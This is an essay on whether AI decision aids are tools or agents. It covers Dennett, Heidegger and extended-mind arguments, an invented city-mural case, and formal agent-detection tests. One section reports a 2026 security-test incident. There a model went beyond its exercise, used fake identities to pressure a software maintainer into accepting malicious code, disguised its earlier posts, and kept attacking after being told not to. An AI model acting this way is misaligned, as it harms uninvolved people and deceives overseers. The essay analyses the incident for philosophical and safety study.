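# AI decision tools as instruments or agents in human judgement and self-understanding

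## The question, its terms and an example

A decision aid is any computational system whose output a person uses in deciding what to believe or do. Banks use programs to estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, radiologists read scans with software that marks suspicious spots, and many people ask chatbots about their dilemmas. The software can be old or simple. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who use such systems in their daily work, and defined decision-support systems to include hand-written rules as well as machine learning.

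People disagree about whether these systems are tools. The historian Yuval Harari told an American television programme that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", since it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, quotes the remark and rejects it. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself. Since current machines do none of this, she concludes that AI is a tool and that people should keep it firmly under their control. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also reject the idea that large models are intelligent agents, but they group them with writing, print and internet search, as ways for people to draw on what others have found out. The question seems to matter a good deal because people read an instrument and check it now and then, whereas they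 listen to an agent, argue with it, and may hold it to account.

An instrument is a thing people use for a purpose supplied by its user or maker, like a hammer or a barometer. "Agent" has several meanings. In the widest philosophical sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, but philosophers have usually meant a being that acts intentionally and, typically, for reasons. Computer scientists require much less. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, cited in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition in the AI industry. They note that OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic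 stresses a model's control over its own process. They propose measuring degrees of agency instead, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

So Harari could be right in the textbook's sense while Margaryan is right in hers. A more modest term, "minimal agent", means a system that directs its behaviour at goals and adapts to the results of its actions. Researchers have devised formal tests for this, but a system could pass them and still fall far short of being a moral agent, a being that others can properly hold to moral demands and blame for failing to meet them.

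### Three kinds of decision aid

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system partly as one that produces "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Three kinds of tool matter most to the person deciding. A score is a decision aid that returns a number or a label. An adviser gives recommendations and arguments in language. An executing system carries out steps itself.

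Behind a typical score stands a model that developers have trained on past cases with known answers. In the simplest version the model multiplies each measured feature of a new case by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)}}$$

Here the *x*'s are the features, the *w*'s their weights, *b* a constant and *p* the estimated probability that the case belongs to some class, such as borrowers who default. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the estimates fit the known answers as closely as possible. Larger models stack many layers of such sums, but they can also output a probability. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8 belong to the class. Somebody still has to choose the threshold above which a borrower counts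 as "high risk", and that choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

AI advisers today are mostly large language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train a model on a very large body of text and other material, from which it learns patterns. They then refine it, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that are correct. When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, selects one, appends it, and repeats. Many models also generate pages of intermediate working before the answer. The model produces both its recommendation and the accompanying reasons through this same process.

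An executing system is usually a language model with access to other software. The model writes an instruction, such as to open a web page or send an email. A surrounding program, called scaffolding, carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next instruction. This continues until the task is finished or something stops it. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Executing systems fit this description, but the term "executing system" leaves open whether they are agents in any sense a philosopher would accept.

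The kind of output a system produces does not determine how much power it has. The radiologists whom Lee and colleagues interviewed used software that flagged anomalies, but they made the final decision themselves. The bankers used software that returned an approval or a denial, and they only explained the result to the customer. Both programs produced labels, but the hospital and the bank gave those labels different roles in the decision.

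### The mural

In this invented case, a city council has to decide what to do about a mural that a painter finished in the city hall lobby in 1936 under a public works programme. It shows the city's founders at a long table and, around the edges, the farm workers who fed them, drawn as grinning, stooping caricatures. Descendants of those workers have asked the council to act. The council can keep the mural as it is, cover it, or move it to a museum. Somebody has painted a hedge over four of the figures, and no record survives of who did it or when. If the painter did it in the 1930s, perhaps he had second thoughts. If the city did it in the 1960s, an earlier council may already have heard this complaint and covered the figures in response.

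The council's staff use three decision aids. The first is a score from a model that analyses pigment and brushwork, which gives a probability of 0.8 that the overpainting dates from after 1950. A member of staff gives the whole file to the second, an adviser, which recommends covering the mural with a removable screen and supplies two pages of reasons. The city clerk then tells the third, an executing system, to get the matter ready for the next meeting. It writes the report on which the council will vote and books a contractor to install the screen, with a deposit that the city loses if it cancels.

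In *Dating Ancient Paintings of Mogao Grottoes Using Deeply Learnt Visual Codes*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) describe a model they built to assign Buddhist cave murals in north-western China to one of six periods by colour, brush lines and other features of style. They used 3,860 images from 194 caves, then applied the model to seven paintings whose dates experts had disputed, and a specialist in the site approved the results. The period labels on the training images came from historians at the Dunhuang Research Academy, so the model extends their datings to other murals, on the assumption that style changed from one period to the next.

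Real councils have faced much the same choice. The lobby of Santa Monica's city hall in California has a mural by Stanton Macdonald-Wright, *History of Santa Monica and the Bay District*, unveiled in 1939 (City of Santa Monica, 2023). In May 2021 the council voted 6 to 1 to hang a woven screen over panels that show Native Americans kneeling before Spanish conquistadors (Casuso, *Council Votes to Cover Historic Mural in City Hall Lobby*, 2021). Nine months later it unanimously reversed that decision, directing staff to drop the screen, consult residents and add artwork that would tell a fuller story of the city (motion reproduced in Santa Monica Conservancy, *City Council Unanimously Approves Request to Cease Installation of Temporary Scrim*, 2022). The consultation ran through 2023, and in February 2024 the council approved measures including explanatory panels and a new work for the lobby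 (City of Santa Monica, *City Hall Mural*).

A choice like this calls for historical, ethical and aesthetic knowledge. The historical questions are who painted the figures, for whom, and what viewers made of them at the time. The ethical questions are what a city owes to people insulted by a mural on its walls, and whether it owes anything to the dead painter. The aesthetic questions are whether the picture is any good and whether it mocks the workers or the founders. These questions are hard to separate. In August 2019 the San Francisco school board voted 4 to 3 to cover a 1930s mural of George Washington's life, having earlier voted to paint over it. The mural's defenders argued that it had artistic merit and criticised Washington, according to The Art Newspaper's *San Francisco school board votes to preserve but conceal a controversial mural*. Opponents answered that its images of a slain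 Native American and of slaves at work were racist and damaging to students. Whether the mural criticises Washington is a question about both the painter's purpose and the picture's effect on viewers. The answer bears on whether a school may display the mural but cannot settle that alone, because a picture may hurt a student even if its painter was on her side.

### Five stages of deliberation

Deliberation is working out what to do by framing a question, gathering evidence, forming options, weighing them and settling on one. A forerunner of this list appears in the American philosopher John Dewey's *How We Think* (1910), which divides reflection into five steps, from a felt difficulty to the acceptance or rejection of a proposed solution. In one of Dewey's cases, a student sees from a clock on 16th Street in New York that it is 12.20 and remembers an engagement at 124th Street at one. The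 student has to work out how to get there in time (framing). The streetcar took an hour on the way down (evidence), but the student could also take an elevated line or a subway express (options). The student might lose time looking for a subway station, but the express is quicker and stops nearer the engagement (weighing), so the student takes the subway (settling) and arrives by one. Dewey warned that the steps can run together and that there is no fixed rule for how far to carry each of them. The order can also vary, since people often go back for more evidence while weighing their options.

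Decision aids can enter at any point in this process. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in a widely used scheme from automation research, divided the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Their scheme begins after somebody has set the task, so it leaves out framing, where a language model can also play a part. If the clerk asks the adviser whether to keep, cover or move the mural, she has already framed the question as a choice among those three options. If she asks what the city should do about the lobby, the adviser may suggest a second painting on the opposite wall, which gives the council a different question to consider. People in Santa Monica changed their question in roughly this way between 2021 and 2022.

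The dating score enters only at the evidence stage, provided everyone remembers what it is evidence of. The adviser supplies an option and much of the weighing. Before the vote that is supposed to settle the matter, the executing system has already made smaller decisions, including which contractor to hire and which objections to leave out of the report, and the deposit has made one option cheaper than the others. An aid can also influence judgement too early. Dewey describes a doctor who fixes on a particular disease before examining the patient properly, and so stops thinking too soon. Two pages of fluent reasons for a screen could have the same effect on councillors if they read them before going to see the wall.

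Calculation means deriving a result from given inputs by a fixed procedure or a trained model, while judgement means deciding a particular case well where no rule settles it. The 0.8 was calculated. Deciding how much the date of a hedge should count against the wishes of the workers' descendants takes judgement, because no accepted formula converts one into the other. A system can still produce an answer, and part of the dispute is whether that answer counts as judgement.

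Self-understanding is a person's grasp of their own reasons, values and character, and also a society's picture of what human beings are. Suppose a councillor votes for the screen and a resident asks her why. If she repeats the reasons in the adviser's two pages, she may not be able to tell whether they led her to vote that way or whether she found them afterwards and took them for her own.

### What a system is, how people treat it, and how they ought to

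The dispute between Harari and Margaryan mixes three separate questions: what a system is, how people treat it, and how people ought to treat it. Margaryan argues that people should keep machines under control because machines lack intention. That conclusion may well be right, but the premise alone doesn't establish it. Cities let traffic lights decide who drives first, although nobody considers them agents, and keep fairly close control over police officers, who are agents. How much a system should be allowed to decide also depends on how reliable it is, how much harm its mistakes do, and who can correct them.

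The same difficulty came up at a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers in May 2026, which Facal (2026) summarises in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued there that large language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so are not agents in any meaningful sense. Her more immediate worry was that people will increasingly treat them as if they were. Assessing the first claim requires an account of what it takes to have a belief, while assessing the second requires observing users. On the second, Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which people using AI agents were unsure how far the system might go once they gave it an instruction, and hesitated to give one.

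How people treat machines can matter whether the machines are instruments or agents. Alexis Morin-Martel, another speaker at the symposium, pointed out that people who can no longer tell whether they are dealing with a person or a program may grow suspicious of everyone and stop giving other people the treatment due to someone who can explain and apologise.

Dominic Martin, an ethicist, concluded that debate should start from the normative question at hand, such as who is responsible, and leave aside whether AI systems are truly conscious. This is good advice up to a point, since it lets a council act without first settling the philosophy of mind. But what people ought to do with a system depends partly on what the system can do, so Jeff Sebo's suggestion at the same event, to ask which particular capacities matter for the question at hand, seems the better guide. Suppose the council votes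 to keep the mural uncovered, the city loses its deposit, and the clerk explains that "the system decided to book". Her words show how she treats the system, but whether it decided anything depends on what it is, and a taxpayer can reasonably ask whether the city ought to accept that explanation.

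## What makes something an instrument

Nobody would take a clerk seriously if she broke a window and said that the hammer had decided to do it. "The system decided to book" is harder to dismiss, because the system hired the contractor and committed the deposit without her. Aristotle imagined instruments that work by themselves in the *Politics*, in the fourth century BC. He wrote that if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. The remark is part of a defence of slavery that sorts instruments into lifeless ones, such as a ship pilot's rudder, and living ones, such as the pilot's lookout. Aristotle describes a slave as an instrument for handling other instruments.

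The defence is repugnant, but the lookout is a useful example. He watches the sea, decides whether a dark shape is a rock, and shouts, so he is an agent by anyone's standard. He is also the pilot's instrument, because the pilot steers by what the lookout sees. Being an instrument in this sense means serving someone else's purpose, and agents can do that. So people's use of AI for their own ends does not show that AI is not an agent.

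Margaryan distinguishes three rival pictures of AI: a competitor that displaces people, a collaborator that works beside them, and a tool that people use on some object to reach their own goals. She cites critics of the collaborator picture who say that collaboration requires agents of similar status, with comparable intentions and moral responsibility. If they are right, current AI systems don't collaborate. But something can fall well short of a person and still be more than a simple tool. A sheepdog, for example, herds sheep with great skill but isn't usually considered a partner in the farm.

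Jon Dron, who researches learning technology at Athabasca University in Canada, also uses the example of sheepdogs in his essay *Just a metatool?*. He defines a tool as an object that somebody uses to do something to something else, for a purpose, and that extends what they can do. By this definition a dish sponge is a tool, but a dishwasher is an appliance, because a person only loads it and the machine does the washing. Aristotle's self-moving shuttle would be an appliance too. Dron argues that generative AI also does the work itself but, unlike a dishwasher, does work that nobody designed in detail and uses other software to do it. He calls such a system a "metatool". The user's tools are the prompts, much as the shepherd's tools are the commands. Dron worries that people who call generative AI a tool will overestimate how much of the thinking is theirs.

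Whether the clerk's system counts as an instrument therefore depends on which feature matters. It is an instrument in the broad sense because she supplied the purpose, but it isn't a tool by Dron's definition because it organised the work.

### Heidegger's hammer

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger examined how people encounter tools in ordinary life, before they have any theory about them, and argued that nothing is a tool on its own. A hammer is for driving nails, which are for joining boards into walls, which keep out the weather. The philosopher David Holtgrave, who applies this account to AI in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), points out that if 3D printing made nails unnecessary, a hammer would stop being a tool for building, even though its shape and weight would not change.

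Heidegger also noticed that people pay little attention to a tool while using it skilfully. A carpenter who hammers well thinks about the shelf she is building. She notices the hammer when its head comes loose, when she can't find it, or when it lies in her way. His English translators usually call a tool in smooth use "ready-to-hand" and a thing inspected as an object with properties "present-at-hand".

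If Heidegger is right, whether a program is a tool depends on the practice around it and cannot be determined from its code. In a hospital, for example, software that marks suspicious spots serves diagnosis, and diagnosis serves treatment. But people can recede from attention as tools do. A surgeon may take a scalpel without thinking about the nurse who passed it, yet the nurse is still an agent. Heidegger did put human beings in a different category from equipment, but not because they are more noticeable. Decision aids that recede from attention also carry a risk, because people seldom check what they have stopped noticing.

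### Holtgrave's robot-painter

Holtgrave grants that somebody could define agency so that current AI has it, but he doubts that anyone should describe AI as having agency when a human agent is also involved.

1. An agent description has to explain something that a description naming only the human does not. One can say that a toaster acted when it toasted the bread, but "the painter toasted the bread" leaves nothing out.
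2. Someone who masters a machine makes a second agent unnecessary. A painter buys a robot that paints on command. It draws single lines well but botches complicated orders. Over time the painter learns how to break the orders down and what results to expect, until working with the robot is like working with a brush. A flaw in the picture is then the painter's mistake.
3. Bystanders who lack this practical knowledge see the robot moving and say that the robot made the picture. If they knew what the painter knows, they would have to agree with the painter.
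4. People can plausibly gain the same kind of knowledge of AI.

He concludes that people see AI as an agent because they don't yet know how to use it. He thinks this is also when they adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires to help predict what it will do.

An obvious objection to the fourth step is that large models are black boxes, whose inner workings even their makers cannot readily interpret. Holtgrave replies that research may make the models easier to interpret, and that in any case a photographer can master a camera by trial and error without knowing the physics inside it. The second reply is a good one, since plenty of people use language models skilfully with no idea what the weights are doing.

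Unlike a camera, a language model may respond differently to the same input. Holtgrave replies that people can intend a result that depends partly on chance, as the Dada artists did, and as anyone who throws dice does. But some systems also vary their behaviour to reach a particular result, trying a second route when the first fails, and then a third. The comparison with dice doesn't explain this kind of variation, because dice don't come up six more often when the player needs a six.

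Holtgrave also considers a building worker, who is both an agent and, in a sense, a tool of the construction site. If the building fails, he says, nobody could plausibly blame it on the managers' lack of practical knowledge in handling the worker. This seems right about the worker, but it undermines what he says about the robot. Managers might know a worker well enough to predict her every move, and she would still be an agent, so mastery can't be what removes agency. She must be an agent because of some fact about her, such as having reasons of her own. If so, the status of an AI system also depends on what the system is like, which is a question Holtgrave wanted to avoid.

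### The July 2026 incident

A security test in July 2026 offers a harder case than the robot-painter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, set several models the exercise of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs a model acted outside the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic, the developer of Claude Mythos 5, reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that nine of those 10 were among that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no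 resulting harm.

Much of this looks like people mishandling a tool. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs they had set up the task wrongly, leaving the model no apparent way to solve it within the intended limits. They had not told it to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the case with similar ones at AI companies and said, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

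AISI does not think its own mistakes fully explain what happened, because in some runs the model behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Later experiments support that view. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point in the worst run just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, software periodically summarises the model's earlier work, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed attacks.

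After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and behaviour. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three of the seven models.

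Holtgrave could take some comfort from the instruction, which worked in 22 of 25 samples. Users who state plainly what they want will usually get it. The replays are also imperfect evidence because they really were simulations, and a model that detected this had some reason to treat the maintainer as fictional. The researchers left one model out of this part of the study because it raised that possibility too often. They offer two explanations for Mythos 5's behaviour. It may have engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching the conclusion that let it continue, or its safety training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The second sounds more like a manufacturing fault, but both explanations concern the model rather than the skill of its users.

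"Mishandled tool" describes fairly well how the incident got out of the laboratory and identifies what the testers need to fix, but it describes the attack itself poorly. The fake accounts, the pressure on the maintainer and the edited posts have little to do with one another as malfunctions, but they fit together as steps towards getting the code accepted, and so towards completing the exercise. The agent description is therefore justified by Holtgrave's own first premise, since it explains more than a description that names only the testers. It also gives some idea of what the model would try next if one route closed. Greater practical knowledge would not make the agent description redundant. AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit. That is practical knowledge, but it resembles a shepherd's knowledge of a dog, which is largely knowledge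 of what the dog goes after and how.

The incident is evidence only of minimal agency. AISI could not establish when, or how far, the model's processing reflected that it was acting on real people, and the episode gives no reason to think that anyone could fairly blame the model. Calling every machine a tool is appealing partly because a person always remains answerable for the harm. Owners also answer for their dogs, so a city or a testing institute could accept that a system is a minimal agent and still hold people answerable for what it does.

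### How plain tools shape their users

Margaryan herself warns that people may come to depend on the logic that AI tools encode, even though calling something a tool can also suggest that it doesn't affect how its user thinks. Philosophers of technology have argued that much simpler devices affect their users' thinking too.

The American philosopher Don Ihde, in *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), distinguished several relations between people and technology. People look through some devices, such as spectacles, and read others, such as thermometers. They deal with some machines almost as they would with another person, and leave others, such as central heating, running in the background. In each case the device changes what they experience. A telescope magnifies the mountains of the moon but no longer shows the moon in its place in the sky. People read the council's dating score as they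 would a thermometer, and it too draws attention to one thing at the expense of others. Once the hedge has a number for its date, councillors will probably argue about the date, even if the workers' descendants don't much care when somebody painted it.

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher who developed Ihde's ideas, applied them to moral decisions in *Moralizing Technology* (2011). His main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The image shows the fetus as if it were separate from the mother's body, and its measurements are compared with a norm, so it appears as a possible patient. Because a scan can reveal an abnormality while abortion is still an option, expectant parents now have a decision to make, and even refusing the scan is a choice. The scanner changes the decision they face without recommending anything or pursuing a goal.

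Instruments can also favour one party over another. *AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives an example from William Cronon's history of Chicago. In the nineteenth century, the city's grain trade sorted grain into standard grades so buyers no longer had to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain what was wrong with a system that looked merely technical. People refused credit because of their score may have a similar difficulty.

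In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some tools are literally part of their users' minds. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers held that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if everyone would call it thinking were it to happen inside the head. On this view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address. They found his case convincing because he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts its contents automatically, and accepted each entry in the past.

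A chatbot on a phone can have the first three features, but it usually lacks the fourth because it composes sentences that its user has never considered or accepted. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that human beings have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and other materials, and he compares present fears with the complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken memory. He also cites research on professional Go players, whose moves became more original after programs had beaten the best of them. But he adds that people will have to learn what to trust and when. This doesn't fit the original example well, since Otto doesn't wonder whether to trust his notebook. An answer that has to be weighed each time seems closer to a colleague's suggestion than to a memory, and the councillor who adopted the AI's two pages of reasons may have trusted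 them as Otto trusts his notebook, when she should have questioned them.

### Views that reject both labels

Farrell and colleagues compare large models with markets and bureaucracies, as well as with print, rather than with a mind-like partner or a hammer used by one person. A price condenses scattered knowledge about what people want and what things cost to make, and buyers can act on it without knowing the details. Similarly, a large model condenses an enormous body of writing and lets people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's drafts. People imagine an agent because stories about characters are easier to think about than large social systems, and they have long talked about markets and states in the same way.

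The adviser's two-page recommendation about the mural draws on what curators, campaigners and officials have written in other disputes, so it seems sensible for the council to ask whose views it reflects. The council can also expect weak spots. Farrell and Shalizi explain that statistical models do best on average cases and worse on rare ones, often without warning. The model's training text probably contains many arguments about offensive murals and very few about murals on which an unknown person has already painted a hedge.

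Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Their case is stronger for a model that only answers questions than for one that scaffolding connects to other software. According to Farrell and colleagues, intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and devise new goals. The 2025 article allows that an artificial system might do all this one day, but distinguishes large models from "more agentive systems". In the July 2026 incident, a large model was the working part of such a system. It was still a cultural technology in their sense, because it used old human tactics that it had presumably absorbed from human writing. But the system also opened false accounts after a request was turned down, which a library catalogue cannot do. The same model can be a cultural technology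 and, once it has the means to act, part of a minimal agent.

Rainer Mühlhoff, a German philosopher, rejects both labels for political reasons. In his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), he argues that people should stop looking for intelligence inside the chatbot or robot and see AI as a network of machines, companies, data, users and paid workers. This network shapes how people relate to one another and to themselves, and what they know of the world. On this view, the useful questions are who profits, who gains power and who goes unheard. Applied to the July incident, it turns attention from the model to the company that trained it, the institute that gave it internet access and the common practice of testing with safeguards off, all of which deserve attention.

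Mühlhoff presents the network view as an ethical stance that he prefers because it helps people criticise power, not because it is truer than others. But he also says that treating AI systems as people is metaphysically wrong. If that is a claim about what the systems are, it needs an argument about their capacities, which a stance can't supply. And if the network view is only a stance, other people may adopt a different one for other purposes. The software maintainer, for example, had to work out what a persistent stranger would try next, and an account of corporate interests is not much help with that.

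## Tests that identify agents by their behaviour and structure

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a method for making predictions like the software maintainer's, without knowing how the other party works inside. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explains it with the example of a person who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its moves. She could take the physical stance and trace the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. She could take the design stance, find out what the programmers designed the machine to do, and assume that it works, as people do when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin. Or she could take the intentional stance, ask what the machine is trying to achieve and what information it has, work out the best move, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett thought the best chess programs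 of 1971 were already too complex for anyone to predict from the physical or design stance.

Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The system doesn't have to "really" have them. Someone who dislikes the word "belief" can talk about a chess computer's stored information instead and will predict the same moves. People choose a stance for practical reasons, and the computer's opponent, programmer and repairman may each take a different one.

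Many things fail even this undemanding standard. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives the example of a pocket calculator. Saying that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help anyone predict it, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining. An online essay, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, makes a similar point about hammers. It argues that large language models are different, because their output is so much like a person's that facts about network layers and graphics cards hardly help to predict it. This fits the council's adviser. Nobody could forecast its recommendation from its weights, but a clerk who assumed that it was trying to give a balanced and inoffensive answer might well have guessed the screen.

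Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter condition, that talk of goals is worthwhile when it unifies behaviour that a mechanical account treats as unrelated. A thermostat does badly on this condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The council's executing system does better. It writes a report, emails a contractor and pays a deposit, and these actions all help get the matter ready for the meeting. The condition is close to Holtgrave's demand that an agent description explain something extra.

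### Whether the goals are really there

Dennett wrote in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it. A common objection is that this makes agency depend on the observer. A being with unlimited computing power could predict the city clerk atom by atom, without needing to mention what she wants. It seems absurd for her to be an agent for her colleagues but not for this being.

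Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a prediction can only succeed if the world contains some order for it to exploit. He printed pictures of 900 dots in which black and white bars showed through random specks. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there aren't too many specks, it takes fewer bits to send the instruction "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if the data has a description shorter than the full list of dots, even if nobody has found it. With enough specks the pattern disappears, because the list of exceptions gets so long that the description is no shorter than the full list of dots.

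Goals, he argued, are patterns of this sort in behaviour. His most elaborate example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Somebody could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of the cells, and an observer who recognised it could predict what trillions of them would do by thinking about White's best move. An observer who only applied the rule could predict the grid perfectly but would miss a real pattern in it. The being that predicts the clerk from her atoms would likewise miss a real pattern in her behaviour. Dung also holds that goal-directedness in its minimal form consists of objective patterns in behaviour, which people can pick out by taking the intentional stance.

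The reply still leaves observers some choice. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown works harder with a complicated pattern and expects few. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one has found the real pattern. Similarly, one councillor may think the adviser aims to please whoever is asking, while another thinks it aims to be accurate. Both may predict its answers well until the accurate answer is unwelcome.

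### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal and the assumption that it usually does whatever best serves that goal. Some systems are much easier to describe one way than the other. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is mechanically a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" describes it in a few words. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

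To decide between the two descriptions, the researchers calculate how probable each makes the behaviour they have observed. They start by giving "agent" and "device" an equal chance of being right, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, reduces to:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

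Suppose the council's executing system emails a contractor, gets no reply, looks up a second firm and books that one instead. An observer compares two models of it. The agent model has the system trying to get a screen installed, and gives this exact sequence of steps a probability of 0.02. The device model has it following a fixed script, and gives the sequence a probability of 0.005. Both numbers are invented, and both are small because any detailed sequence is unlikely. The result is

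$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.005} = 0.8$$

so the observer should be 80 per cent confident that the system is an agent. Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, which is four to one. An observer who had started out thinking that nine in ten such systems follow scripts would get a different result from the same evidence:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.02}{0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.005} \approx 0.31$$

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device model assumed that the triangle reacted only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move. The agent model assumed that it was heading for one of the balloons and made occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method favoured the device model by a factor of several hundred million. When the triangle went straight to a balloon,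 the method favoured the agent model by a factor of about 900. It also favoured the agent model when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was hard enough that a simple reaction rule would have explained it even less well than the agent model did.

In another run the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The agent model easily beat the device model if it allowed for changes of goal, but lost for the same moves if it didn't. Because the method has to choose between the two models, it classified a triangle that moved at random as a device with probability 0.92, even though neither model described it well.

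These results show that the probability depends heavily on the observer's models. Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling the probability subjective and saying that it reflects the observer's background knowledge. Developers can check a probability like the council's dating score against murals whose dates historians already know, but there is no agreed collection of known agents and devices for checking whether systems rated at 0.8 are agents 80 per cent of the time.

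### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults in this method. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as answering yes or no, its behaviour can already be described so briefly that citing a goal cannot shorten the description. The method also relies only on what a system actually does, so it can mistake luck for purpose. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does so perfectly without having that goal.

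"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe would stay as it was if somebody widened the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way the rest of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

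$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose somebody changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, and gives it enough trials to notice. Heading left now gives it a 0.7 chance, so a mouse that is after the cheese will start heading left. A further experiment separates its goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer makes any difference to whether it gets the cheese, it will stop adjusting to the ice. So it cared about where it ended up only because of the cheese.

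The same test can be applied to a credit score. In an invented example, a bank's model gives a group of borrowers a default probability of 0.3. The bank charges higher interest to anyone with a score above 0.05, and 300 of every 1,000 borrowers in the group default, some because of the extra interest. The bank then gives high scorers an easier repayment plan instead, and only 100 in 1,000 default. The score now has a different effect, but if the developers have frozen the weights, the model will keep returning 0.3 for the same application, so the frozen score fails the test.

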